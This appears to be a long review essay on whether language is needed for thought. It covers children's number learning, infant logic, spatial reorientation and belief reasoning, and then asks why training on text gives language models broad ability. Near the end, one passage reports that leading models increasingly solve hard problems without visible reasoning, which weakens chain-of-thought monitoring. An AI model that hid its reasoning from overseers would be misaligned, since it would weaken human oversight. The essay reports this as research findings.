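Children can recite number words long before they understand them. A two-year-old who can say the words up to "ten" may grab a handful of toys when asked for two. Over the next year or more, children learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three", while taking every larger number word to mean "a lot". At about three and a half, they begin to count out whatever number they are asked for.

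The psychologist Susan Carey thinks the list of number words itself makes this possible. At first, a child can recite the words in order but doesn't know what most of them mean. The child learns the first few by linking them to sets small enough to track, and then notices that each step along the list, from "one" to "two" or from "two" to "three", means one more object in the set. The child guesses that this pattern continues, so "eight" must mean one more than "seven", even though no one can see the difference at a glance.

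The main objection is that this guess seems to require the idea it is supposed to explain. The first three words fit many other patterns. The list might start again after a while, like the days of the week, or every word after "three" might mean "many". To choose the right pattern, a child may already need the idea that each number has a successor. A defender of Carey could reply that children already understand "one more" for sets they can track. But they still have to extend it to sets they cannot track, and according to the objection, learning the list is not enough for that.

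Some researchers conclude that the concept of exact number is innate. *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number* (Spelke, 2017) contrasts Carey's account with Randy Gallistel and Rochel Gelman's proposal that the system of whole numbers is a product of evolution. If Gallistel and Gelman are right, the Mundurukú and the homesigners should already have the concept and lack only a good way to apply it. The homesigners' success with the box fits this view, although someone could know that a set has an exact size without knowing the whole series of numbers.

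Children may also need more than a single insight. According to *Procedures and principles of number*, some Tsimane' who can count out any set correctly still poorly understand basic principles, such as that each number has a successor. How high they could count predicted their understanding, but age and schooling did not reliably predict it. This fits the view that the list of number words is important, but suggests people learn its logic gradually as they use it.

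### Does the tool have to be language?

Some people with aphasia can still do arithmetic after losing their grammar. They learned to count years earlier, so their success is compatible with everything Carey proposes. A person may need a symbol system to acquire a concept, or to keep track of a particular number, even if the language network does not do the calculation.

The symbols may not have to be linguistic either. The same repository describes five experiments in which American children aged three to five matched sets. Knowing a few number words was not enough for them to match the sets exactly. They did better once they understood how to count out a set of a given size, but still sometimes failed.

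Number words and counting methods are often hard to separate. Da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, studied 12 speakers of Awetý, which has twenty number words. Many of the words describe counting on the body. The word for 5 means that a hand is complete, and the word for 20 means "our feet are complete". Speakers matched lines of up to 20 blocks with about 97% accuracy, and series of knocks in random order with 87.5% accuracy. Brazilian Portuguese speakers scored 99% and 93%. But Awetý speakers count with their fingers and toes as they say the words, so the results do not show which of the two they need. The researchers also did not test sets larger than 20, for which Awetý has no number words.

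Having fingers is not enough to keep an exact count. The homesigners sometimes raised one finger for each object they could see, but never one for each knock, when it would have helped most. For two of them, the experimenter switched from knocks to toe taps to leave their hands free, but they still did not use their fingers. They lacked a procedure for counting on them, which most people learn from others.

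Researchers could, in principle, teach such a procedure without words. They could show adults who do not count how to set aside a pebble for every item, then test them with spools dropped into a cup. If the adults' answers became exact, language would not be necessary for keeping track of large sets. The adults might still find arithmetic difficult, because a pile of pebbles provides no single symbol for the whole set.

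## What do words add when people learn new concepts?

Infants can tell two toys from three long before they learn to count, so number words build on an ability children already have. Other words may do the same. What words add depends on how much children can already think when they start to speak.

### Before the first words

Spelke's influential theory of core knowledge holds that children start with six systems, which deal with objects, places, number, shapes, agents and social partners. Each system represents one class of things for particular purposes. The object system leads an infant to expect that a toy behind a screen still exists, but not to work out who wants it. Spelke thinks other animals have similar systems, so something else must explain why only humans go on to science and mathematics.

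Logic does not clearly belong to any of these systems, because "A or B, not A, therefore B" works for any subject. Cesana-Arlotti, Martín and colleagues (2018), in *Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants*, tested this inference by showing films to infants of 12 and 19 months. In one film, a screen hides a snake and a ball whose tops look identical. A cup scoops up one of them, leaving only its top visible. The snake then comes out from behind the screen and goes back, so the cup must contain the ball. Infants looked longer if a ball came out from behind the screen next than if the snake did, averaging 6.1 versus 4.2 seconds at 12 months and 6.2 versus 4.9 seconds at 19 months.

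The infants also seemed to reach the answer before the film ended. When the snake appeared, their pupils widened more than in a version where they had already seen which object went into the cup. They looked from the snake to the cup on 71% of trials, compared with 50% in the other version. But Jasbi, Bohn and colleagues (2019), in *Comment on Cesana-Arlotti et al. (2018)*, point out that the difference in looking was not significant for the 12-month-olds alone. They also suggest that the infants were just keeping track of objects. An infant who remembers one snake and one ball, and then sees the snake, has one object left to place and one cup with unknown contents. Matching the two requires neither "or" nor "not", because the infant never has to consider that the snake might be in the cup.

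Feiman, Mody and Carey (2022), in *The development of reasoning by exclusion in infancy*, used tasks that infants could not solve by this kind of matching. In one, an experimenter hid a toy in one of two containers and showed that the other was empty. Infants failed at 15 months, had fragile success at 17 months and succeeded reliably by 20 months. But a child could pass the way animals can, by avoiding the empty container without becoming more certain that the toy was in the other one.

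A harder test requires the child to become more certain that one cup holds a sticker after learning that another is empty. Mody and Carey (2016), in *The emergence of reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism in early childhood*, hid one sticker in a pair of cups and another in a second pair, then showed the child that one cup was empty. The other cup in that pair had to contain a sticker, while each cup in the other pair only might. On training trials, a single cup replaced one of the pairs, so the child could tell that it held a sticker without ruling out another cup. A child guessing among the three possible cups would choose the one certain to hold a sticker 33% of the time.

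| Age | Chose the certain cup when it stood alone | Chose the certain cup when they had to rule out its partner |
|---|---|---|
| 2½ | 47% | 36% |
| 3 | 60% | 58% |
| 4 | 71% | 64% |
| 5 | 72% | 76% |

The youngest children almost never chose the empty cup, but they picked among the other three at random. Children also start to say "or" at about three, so the word might help them make the inference. But the youngest children did not do very well even when the certain cup was on its own, and the gap between their two scores was not reliably larger than for older children. They may have had too many cups to keep in mind.

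Other studies suggest that toddlers can reason this way when the task is easier. Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda (2024), in *A Continuity in Logical Development*, found that 36 children aged 2.3 to 3.2 years considered and rejected alternatives when learning a word, learning a fact about a person and working out who had won a race. In *Three-Year-Old Children Can Reason via Disjunctive Syllogism*, 73 three-year-olds reliably picked a machine that was certain to produce the gumball they wanted over one that only might. The researchers conclude that children can reason this way before they understand words for logical concepts.

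Words may still make the inference easier. In *Logical language and the development of reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism*, Grigoroglou, Hackeek and Ganea (2024) gave children a short training before the test. The two-and-a-half-year-olds passed if they had heard that "there is no coin in" a particular cup, but failed if they had only seen that it was empty. The sentences may have helped children see what an empty cup implied about the other cup in its pair. They probably did not teach the idea of "not", because Mody and Carey's youngest children already avoided empty cups.

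Infants can also grasp "same", but only within limits. In *Representations of Abstract Relations in Infancy*, Hochmann (2022) played infants of 10 to 12 months strings of matching syllables, such as "ba ba ba ba" and "ko ko ko ko", and mismatched strings such as "lo lo lo me". The infants' pupils widened at the mismatched strings when these were rare, but not when they were as common as the matching ones. The infants had therefore learned to expect four matching syllables, even when the syllables were new to them. They formed no such expectation for strings of five or six syllables, or when the length varied between two and four.

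Hochmann suggests that infants represent the pattern as X X X X, with a placeholder for each syllable and no separate symbol for "same". This would explain why toddlers can learn that pairs of identical objects switch on a machine, while children usually fail relational matching until they are four or five. X can stand for a duck and later for a cup, but to match two ducks to two cups, it would have to stand for both at once. A symbol for "same" would apply to both pairs, much as a token may for chimpanzees. Learning the word "same" might supply that symbol, although Hochmann says nobody has tested this directly.

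### Combining what separate systems know

Spelke proposes that language combines information from the core systems. For example, the phrase "left of the blue wall" combines a direction, a colour and an object, and grammar lets speakers make endless new combinations of this kind.

The best-known evidence comes from a task that Ken Cheng designed for rats in 1986. Rats learned where food was in a rectangular box. Cheng then took them out, disoriented them and put them back. Diagonally opposite corners of a rectangle have the same shape, so if one has a long wall on the left and a short one on the right, the other does too. The rats searched the corner where the food had been and the one diagonally opposite equally often, although the walls differed in brightness and the corners had different smells.

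Linda Hermer and Spelke found that toddlers of 18 to 24 months did the same in a small white room with one blue wall, while adults used the wall to choose the right corner. *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition* (Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson, 1999) describes a further study of children aged five to seven. Those who used phrases with "left" and "right" tended to succeed, but success was unrelated to age, non-verbal IQ or vocabulary. This could mean that the phrases help, or that language and spatial memory improve together for some other reason.

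To test whether language was the cause, Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues asked 16 students to search the room while repeating recorded newspaper articles word by word. The students behaved like toddlers and rats, searching both the correct corner and the opposite one. Another group copied a rhythm instead and used the blue wall normally, even though that task was at least as difficult. In further experiments, people repeating speech could still notice and remember both the colours and the shape of the room, but they seemed unable to combine the two.

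But the students always did the speech trials first, and the researchers had told them only to notice something that would happen, not that they would have to find an object. Ratliff and Newcombe repeated the experiment in *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms*. In 2008 they reported that people could use the coloured wall while repeating speech if they knew what the task would be. A spatial task interfered at least as much as speech did, and neither interfered in a larger room. The original result may therefore reflect how people divide their attention more than a need for sentences.

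Toddlers also do better in larger rooms. Amy Learmonth, Nora Newcombe and Janellen Huttenlocher found that toddlers used a coloured wall to work out direction when the room had four times the floor area. Distant landmarks are better guides to direction than close ones, so it may make sense to ignore a coloured wall in a tiny room. Giorgio Vallortigara's group found that chicks and fish can also combine coloured landmarks with the shape of an enclosure. Toddlers, chicks and fish don't know the phrase "left of the blue wall", so language cannot be necessary to combine these cues.

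Infants also seem to combine information about objects with information about people. Cesana-Arlotti, Kovács and Téglás (2020), in *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world*, showed 14-month-olds a hand that repeatedly chose one toy over another, such as a car over a ball. The toys then went behind screens that left only their identical tops visible, and the ball briefly came out from behind its screen. Infants looked for an average of 10 seconds when the hand then reached for the ball, and 6.9 seconds when it reached for the car. They may have located the car by simple matching rather than logic, but they still had to connect where it was with what the person wanted.

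Another, more basic problem with the theory is that a child who understands "left of the blue wall" must already be able to combine a direction with a colour. Otherwise, the phrase would mean nothing more than its separate words. Spelke could reply that grammar combines the two, producing a new thought. That might explain how people combine ideas so freely, but these experiments tested only one combination, and toddlers can manage it without the phrase.

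### Noticing relations

Words might instead help people notice relations that they would otherwise miss. Gentner's test with deaf children in Istanbul built on experiments that she and Jeffrey Loewenstein published in 2005. Hearing preschoolers also struggled to match shelves across the two boxes. This was especially hard when each shelf held a distinctive object and the objects were in a different order in the second box, because children went to the matching object instead of the matching shelf. Children who heard the experimenter describe the positions with words such as "top", "middle" and "bottom" did much better, and they still had an advantage days later, when the experimenter no longer used the words.

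In *Relational language helps children reason analogically*, children aged 3½, 5 and 7 had to match things in two pictures by their roles while ignoring a tempting match in appearance. All three age groups did better when they heard words for the relation, and did as well as children who had no tempting match to ignore. This suggests that the words helped them resist a distraction, much as numerals helped Boysen's chimpanzees resist the larger pile of sweets.

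Words can help children match relations without naming them. In *Preschoolers Represent Abstract Relations Predicated on Kind Membership*, Zhu (2025) asked children to match cards by whether the two animals on each were the same kind. A card showing two cats, for example, matched one showing two frogs rather than one showing a dog and a cow. Without help, four-year-olds scored 52%, and guessing would give 50%. In another version, the experimenter named every animal during training but not during the test. Across training and test combined, four-year-olds scored 69% and five-year-olds 82%, but three-year-olds scored only 53%.

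Hearing "cat" twice might have helped only because the repetition drew attention to the match. Zhu therefore used unfamiliar creatures and gave some children nouns ("this one's a dax") and others adjectives ("this is a daxy one"). Both groups heard the same amount of repetition, but four- and five-year-olds scored 69% with nouns and 55% with adjectives. The nouns seem to have drawn their attention to what kind of creature each one was. The adjective group came close to scoring significantly above chance (p = .06), so repetition may have helped a little.

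Zhu's nouns could not have supplied a symbol for "same", because they named the animals and not the relation. The children probably had some grasp of sameness already but did not realise that the game was about kinds. Ivan Kroupin and Susan Carey also got four-year-olds to pass a standard matching test with training meant to change what they looked for. Christie and Gentner found that teaching the words "same" and "different" helped too. So it is unclear whether those words gave children a new symbol or just told them what to look for, as Zhu's nouns probably did.

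### Talking about beliefs

Language might contribute more to thinking about beliefs, because beliefs are invisible. Jill and Peter de Villiers have argued that sentences such as "she thinks that the toy is in the box" give children a way to represent beliefs. The whole sentence can be true even when the toy is somewhere else, so a child who learns how such sentences work has a model of how a person's belief can be false.

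Two training studies from 2003 tested whether teaching these sentences helps. In one, Courtney Hale and Helen Tager-Flusberg trained preschoolers who had failed false-belief tasks. One group practised sentences about what someone said, such as a boy who said he had kissed one puppet when he had kissed another. A second group practised false-belief tasks, and a third practised sentences with relative clauses. The first group improved on false-belief tests but the third did not, so general practice with complicated grammar was not enough.

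But the group that practised false-belief tasks also improved, without getting any better at the sentences, so mastering the grammar cannot be the only way to understand false belief. Besides grammar, the lessons about speech also taught children that what a person says can be untrue.

Heidemarie Lohmann and Michael Tomasello tried to separate these influences with three-year-olds. Some children talked with an adult about deceptive objects, which looked like one thing but were another, without using words such as "think". Others practised sentences with "think" and "know" but saw no deceptive objects. Both groups improved, and children who had both kinds of training improved most. Children who saw the deceptive objects with hardly any talk about them did not improve.

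This is good evidence that conversation helps children understand belief, and that the sentences add something. It is weaker evidence that children think about belief in sentences of this kind, since talk without them also worked. It is also hard to explain how adults with aphasia can pass false-belief tasks after losing their grammar if people continue to need such sentences to think about belief. The results fit better with the view that language is a scaffold, and with evidence from deaf signers that children learn much about other minds from what people tell them.

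### Learning with and without names

In most of these studies, children who hear more words may also learn more about the task. Some experiments with adults control for this by varying only whether people get names. In one by Lupyan, David Rakison and James McClelland, people learned which aliens to approach and which to avoid. After each choice, everyone found out whether they were right, and some also got a nonsense name for that type of alien. The names added no information, but people who got them learned faster. In a follow-up, linking each type of alien to something non-verbal did not help.

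In seven experiments, Zettersten and Lupyan (2020) had adults sort items into new categories based on colours or shapes. The categories had the same structure throughout, but some people saw colours or shapes that are easy to name in English, while others saw ones that are hard to name. Those with nameable features learned faster and made fewer mistakes. Zettersten and Lupyan suggest that a short name makes it easier to think of a possible rule. A rule such as "it depends on the red part" is easier to keep in mind and test than one about a pinkish-purplish colour.

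Colours with common names may also be more familiar or easier to remember, so the advantage might not come entirely from the names. The alien experiment avoids this problem, because the researchers decided who received names for the same pictures. Lupyan et al. cite both kinds of work as evidence that language has a causal role in human cognition. That conclusion is reasonable, but the role may be modest, because people who were given no names, or features that are hard to name, still learned, only more slowly.

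### Does learning through words mean thinking in words?

A label could speed up learning by directing people's attention to the features that matter, or by becoming part of the thought itself. If it only directs attention, people should no longer need it once they know where to look. The lasting benefit of "top", "middle" and "bottom" fits this prediction, and so does the success of Zhu's four-year-olds on test cards that nobody named. Neither result is decisive, because the children could have been saying the words to themselves. An experimenter could check this by having them repeat something irrelevant during the test.

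The alien experiment is some evidence that names do more than a non-verbal cue can, since the non-verbal association did not help. But names might just be better cues, because people have used them to sort things all their lives. To show that a word supplies a format for thought, researchers would need to find something that people cannot represent without it, however well other cues direct their attention. Hochmann's proposal about "same" could pass this test, but crows succeed at relational matching, so the symbol probably does not have to be a word.

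Fedorenko and colleagues accept that teaching children words such as "same" can help them with some relational tasks, and that calling a large object "daddy" and a small one "baby" can draw attention to size. Someone can learn a concept through words without thinking in words afterwards, as Carruthers's distinction between channel and medium implies. Fedorenko and colleagues also accept that lacking language delays some kinds of reasoning and harms many aspects of cognition. They expect this because children learn so much about the world from other people.

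This agrees with much of the scaffolding view, at least where words supply information or direct attention, but not with the claim that children's thinking depends on language at an early stage. Fedorenko and colleagues argue against that claim because the language network is already separate from the systems for reasoning in young children, and some children without access to language can still reason in complex ways.

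In children, as in adults, language could still help other brain systems even though the language network is separate from them. The youngest children in the relevant scans were about four and had already been learning words for years. Fedorenko and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know little about how the network changes between six months and three years, because toddlers rarely lie still enough for precise scans.

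## Why might training on language produce general ability?

Names help people learn new categories, partly because each name marks a distinction that someone else has already found useful. Language models are trained on trillions of words of human writing, which contain these distinctions. Lupyan et al. think this is why training on text has made models so versatile, and that we can learn something about human intelligence from it too.

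### From words to a model of the world

One argument starts from the fact that a single word can group many different cases. "Debt" covers a mortgage, an overdue library book and a favour owed to a neighbour. Someone who knows the word can reason about all of these without working out each time what they have in common.

Few people could invent many such abstractions alone. The Nicaraguan homesigners used money but never invented a way to count large sets, whereas children who hear number words learn to count within a few years. Lupyan et al. think every language's vocabulary contains thousands of abstractions that are much easier to learn than to reinvent.

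Tomasello and Henrich use cumulative culture to explain human abilities: each generation inherits what earlier ones worked out and adds to it. A model trained on text inherits some of this knowledge, but not the many skills that people teach by demonstration and never write down.

Finally, predicting text well takes more than counting word sequences. A model can learn by counting that "morning" often follows "Good", but counting does not help much with a sentence nobody has written before, whether it is about a recipe, a scientific finding or how someone feels. To complete "She had 412 sheep and sold 137, so she had", a model could memorise the answer to every possible subtraction, but learning to subtract takes far less memory. Lupyan et al. conclude that a powerful enough learner will recover much of the structure that produced the text, which is the world as people experience it.

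Language models acquire abilities from text that some theorists thought a learner needed before it could learn language. One is systematicity. For example, a system that understands "Mary loves John" should also understand "John loves Mary". Untrained networks are not systematic, but they become more so as they learn from text. The transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can also learn to classify images, so its design does not seem to contain special machinery for language.

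The argument's weak point is that training rewards anything that improves prediction, including shortcuts. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) describes models that did well on a test by relying on which words tend to occur together, then fell to chance when researchers removed those clues. We therefore have to test how much of the world's structure a model recovers, because we can't infer it from the training method alone.

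### How a vocabulary compresses experience

Speakers of a language with more words can make finer distinctions, but they have more to learn and remember. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) make the claim that words are compact precise by measuring both sides of this trade-off in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

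Let M be what the speaker has in mind, W the word the speaker chooses, and U the feature of the world that the listener wants to know about. Complexity, I(M;W), is how much the choice of word depends on what the speaker has in mind. Informativeness, I(W;U), is how much the word tells the listener about U. An efficient vocabulary makes this quantity as small as possible:

I(M;W) − β I(W;U)

The number β sets how much informativeness is worth compared with simplicity.

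Suppose a forest has eight equally common kinds of mushroom. Four are edible and four poisonous, and half of each group are large. Identifying one kind out of eight takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A vocabulary of two words that each cover four kinds has a complexity of 1 bit, and one of four words that each cover two kinds has a complexity of 2 bits.

| Vocabulary | Complexity | Information about the exact kind | Information about safety |
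|---|---|---|---|
| One word for all mushrooms | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| "Edible" and "poisonous" | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| "Large" and "small" | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Four words combining size and safety | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| A name for each kind | 3 bits | 3 bits | 1 bit |

If listeners care only about safety and β is 2, "edible" and "poisonous" score 1 − 2 × 1 = −1, the best score in the table. The four-word vocabulary scores 0, because its extra bit gives listeners no information they want. If β is below 1, a single word for all mushrooms is best, because even the safety words add more to the score than they subtract from it.

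Zaslavsky and colleagues applied this measure to colour names in American English and 110 languages of non-industrialised societies. Speakers of those 110 languages had named 330 coloured chips. The researchers used an existing model of colour vision to represent how easily people confuse similar shades, then calculated how informative a vocabulary could be at each level of complexity. All the languages came close to this limit. Changing β alone produced artificial vocabularies that resembled many of the real ones. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extended the approach to names for objects and animals.

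Nobody designed these vocabularies to be efficient. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) simulated how they could have become efficient, using neural networks that learned colour names from earlier networks and used them to communicate. The networks developed efficient, human-like systems, but did so less clearly when they only learned from earlier networks or only communicated. This agrees with Lupyan et al.'s view that vocabularies improve as they pass through many minds.

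The process may not depend on anything peculiar to humans. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues had networks play a game that required telling colours apart. The networks' colour names were about as efficient as human ones, but this depended on the networks having to use separate symbols instead of a continuous signal.

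The efficiency of colour names is good evidence that vocabularies can compress experience well, but weak evidence about words such as "justice", for which we have no agreed map of possible meanings. The listener in this model also knows in advance what the words refer to, whereas a language model has to work that out from text.

The Decoder reports that researchers at Meta and New York University call text a lossy compression of reality and think models should also learn from images and video. Lupyan et al. could agree that text omits a great deal, because their argument requires only that it keeps what matters for abstract reasoning, even if it leaves out much of what someone needs to catch a ball.

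### Would other training data work as well?

Lupyan et al. say the most direct test would compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data. They expect the networks trained without language to manage the kinds of thinking animals do, but to struggle with analogies, understanding other minds, and the wide range of skills that people learn but don't need for survival.

The closest comparisons so far used fairly small models. In *Rethinking Visual Intelligence*, Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues (2025) compared a video generator of 5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) with a language model of 4 billion. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained small add-on modules, so each model's performance depended mostly on its original training. One test was ARC-AGI, Chollet's set of puzzles about coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works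 out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The video model solved 16.75% of the puzzles and the language model 8%.

The video model also did better in four of five games, including sudoku. After 100 practice examples, it drew an unbroken path between two points on a grid 87% of the time, compared with 20.5% for the language model. The language model did better only at chess, perhaps because people write so much about it.

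These results suggest that training on text is not the best preparation for every kind of abstract problem. But the video model received the grids as pictures, while the language model received them as lines of text. The video model had also learned to generate videos from written descriptions, so its training involved language too.

*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) describes a model with 18 million parameters that was trained only on ARC puzzles, without language. It solved 54.5% of the first version of the test and 8.3% of the harder second version, compared with 15.8% and 1.3% for DeepSeek R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters. A network can therefore learn to find abstract rules in grids without any text. But this model could do nothing else, so it shows skill at one task rather than general ability.

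Models trained on text have been more broadly useful than models trained on video. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that the internet has plenty of both text and video, but by 2024 language models had had a large effect on the world, while video models had been useful mainly for entertainment. Text may contain more of the abstractions that matter, but language models' abilities are also easier to use and notice because people can describe almost any task to them in words.

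### Structure without meaning

Another way to find out what matters about text is to replace some of it with sequences that have structure but no meaning, such as strings of different types of brackets in which every bracket that opens must later close. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained a billion-parameter model on such sequences before training it on text. It needed a third fewer tokens in total to predict text as well as a model trained only on text.

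Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* that meaningless sequences could not replace much of the text used to train a language model. If they could, the abstractions in human vocabulary would seem less important. The models had fewer than a billion parameters and trained first on brackets, computer code, or grids of symbols that change according to a fixed rule. Given the same total computing, none predicted text better than a model trained only on text. Repeating the same 100 million tokens of text worked better than training on any of the artificial sequences.

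Stern and colleagues also found that the choice of starting values for a model's parameters could create an apparent benefit. In one experiment, training first on the changing grids improved the measure of prediction error by 5.4%, but this advantage disappeared when different starting values improved the text-only model by 9%. Adding artificial sequences did help models that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not those that had a billion.

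Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They tested models with up to 7 billion parameters on reading, science and common-sense questions. In 9 of 12 comparisons, briefly training a model on sequences of brackets before its main training raised its average score by at least 0.6 percentage points. The benefit seemed to come from practice at retrieving information from much earlier in a sequence, and had little to do with grammar. It largely disappeared when the main training included no web text.

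The two studies measured different things, so both could be right. Yamaguchi and colleagues' warm-up on brackets also usually beat an equally long warm-up on text. But they restarted part of the training procedure after the warm-up, and Stern and colleagues found that this restart makes a text warm-up less effective.

In both studies, most of the benefit came from text, which supports Lupyan et al.'s claim that natural language contains something more useful than structure alone. The support is limited because the tests were in language, which gives training on text an advantage. A fairer comparison would also include problems unlike those in either type of training.

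### What code and rewards add

The code that leading models learn from is also a product of human culture, and much of it contains English names and comments. Success with code therefore would not show that a model can do without human abstractions. Rewards are a more serious alternative to text. A model rewarded for each correct answer to thousands of mathematics problems can discover methods that nobody demonstrated to it.

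*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) proposes that models should learn to reason through rewards before they learn language. Models would start with games and puzzles that use only a few symbols, where they can try many possibilities, and later transfer the skill to language. The paper leaves open which games would work and how to transfer what models learn from them. If a model trained this way developed general ability with little text, that would be strong evidence against Lupyan et al.

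In practice, developers have done the reverse, but the reward stage still matters a great deal. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on logical proofs whose symbols stand for nothing, so factual knowledge does not help. The paper attributes large recent gains in logic and mathematics to reinforcement learning (training with rewards) and to letting models reason for longer before they answer.

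Success in mathematics contests did not always carry over to these proofs. The model o4-mini reportedly solved 99.5% of the problems in a difficult American contest, slightly more than the related model o3. But on one set of abstract proofs, o4-mini solved 6% and o3 solved 22%. Models also sometimes used a false step in a proof, then correctly rejected the same step when given it on its own.

Newer models have gone much further. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every environment in it, and the leading models scored under 1%. In November 2026, ARC Prize verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. An Anthropic model also settled the invariant subspace problem,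 a mathematical question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that the model constructed a counterexample.

Models that begin with human text can therefore become very general. But developers change the text, code, images and rewards from one model to the next, so we cannot tell from these successes how much each contributes. Lupyan et al. can argue that rewards work only because pretraining supplies something to build on. A critic can reply that pretraining supplies the knowledge, but the model learns to reason with it from rewards.

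### Fluency and thinking

Mahowald and colleagues develop the critic's position by distinguishing formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's words and patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language to do things in the world. Someone with formal competence knows that "the keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet" takes "are" and not "is". Finding the keys requires memory and reasoning that have little to do with grammar. Mahowald and colleagues argue that the human brain handles the two kinds of competence separately, so we should not assume that a system that writes well can also think well.

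Mahowald and colleagues reviewed models up to GPT-4 and found that their formal competence in English was close to human level, but their functional competence was patchy. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but had trouble with three-digit ones. Models sometimes lost track of a situation, as in "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." Mahowald and colleagues concluded that predicting words is enough for formal competence but not necessarily for functional competence. They expected models to need separate components for the two, which developers could build in or which might form during training.

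Many of the failures that Mahowald and colleagues listed are now out of date, and a model that settles open problems in mathematics clearly does more than write grammatically. But developers got there by adding specialised training to text prediction, as Mahowald and colleagues had noticed them starting to do, so the distinction between formal and functional competence has held up better than the list of failures. Mahowald and colleagues also never claimed that models trained on language couldn't acquire functional competence. They accept that people put so much of their knowledge into words that a model could in principle acquire most of it from text.

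Lupyan et al. agree that a model probably uses different mechanisms to match a verb to its subject and to diagnose a patient. But they don't think this makes diagnosis independent of language, since the model learned medicine from text. In an earlier version of their paper, they also say that the pattern of models' successes and failures does not support the distinction. Part of this disagreement is about what "separate" means, since two abilities can use different mechanisms even if the model learned both from the same sentences.

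### Tenenbaum's alternative

Tenenbaum, one of Mahowald's co-authors, cites mice as evidence that the ability to model the world is older than language. Mice learn to move around, handle objects and pursue goals without a huge number of examples, and with brains about a thousandth the size of ours. He infers that brains are built from the beginning to imagine what might happen and weigh the possibilities, and he thinks designers should build AI systems the same way.

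His group has built systems that use a language model for only part of the task. In one experiment, people read descriptions of red and yellow blocks stacked on a table and judged whether more red or yellow blocks would fall off if someone bumped the table. A language model translated each description into a short program that simulated the scene. The researchers ran several simulations and averaged the results, which came close to people's judgements. The language model could be small because the simulation computed the physics.

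In a more ambitious version, the system also determines what the program includes. It might be given the results of a series of canoe races, and then the information that one paddler had a stomach virus. A language model adds to the program how illness could affect effort, and the program then calculates how strong each paddler probably is. The results were closer to people's judgements than those of a language model reasoning alone.

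This is evidence that explicit models of the world can make a system reason more like a person, at least about simple games and physical scenes. It isn't evidence that models trained mainly on text reason badly, because a system can be closer to human judgement without being more accurate. The canoe system also relies on a language model for the fact that a stomach virus makes people weaker, which the model learned from human writing, as Lupyan et al. would expect.

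Tenenbaum criticises current models partly because their abilities are uneven. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on a contest for the best American high-school students, but less than 75% on one for third and fourth graders. He takes such gaps as a sign that these models generalise poorly beyond their training data. Rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3 is hard to reconcile with a strong version of this claim. His argument about efficiency is stronger, because a child still learns to reason from far less data than any leading model.

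The two approaches may also differ less than they seem to. If a model has to simulate the world to predict text well, training on text could produce the world models that Tenenbaum wants to build in. The disagreement would then be about how reliably this happens and how much data it takes.

### Reasoning in words and without them

Besides learning from language, models can use it while they work. A language model does a limited amount of computing for each token it produces. To multiply 47 by 86, it can write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add them to get 4,042. Each result becomes part of the text the model uses for the next step, so it doesn't have to do the whole calculation at once.

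Many tasks become easier for a model if it reasons in words before answering, even without extra training on non-linguistic data. Lupyan et al. compare this to inner speech. The comparison is reasonable, because people also seem to use inner speech to keep track of steps. But the reasoning may not all happen in the words, since the model still has to compute what to write next inside the network.

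The UK AI Security Institute also reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study by Wang et al. (November 2026), found that this ability closely tracked improvements in pretraining.

Language can therefore be very important for training a model even when the model makes little use of it to reason. S.A. and G.S. may likewise have learned to reason partly through language, and they could still reason after losing most of it. But a model that writes nothing down may still use language in some sense, because its internal calculations developed as it learned to predict words and could be organised much like sentences. The lack of visible reasoning shows only that the model did not need to write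 out its steps.

### What can a model's success show about people?

A language model can show that something is possible to learn from text. Mahowald and colleagues argue that language models have overturned some linguists' claim that no learner could pick up the nested structure of sentences just from examples of word sequences. Similarly, if a model learns to draw analogies mainly from text, then text must contain enough information for some learner to do so. This would not show that children learn to draw analogies in the same way, or that they need language to learn it.

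Language models train on far more language than children hear. According to Mahowald and colleagues, a child hears 10 to 100 million words by the age of ten. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that pretraining often uses tens of trillions of tokens, at least 100,000 times as many. With a child's amount of language, models can learn grammar but not much else. In 2023, the best model in a competition limited to this amount scored 86% on a grammar test, just below the human score of 89%. One of Stern and colleagues' models, trained on 50 million tokens, scored 0.024 on a broad set of knowledge and reasoning tests, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

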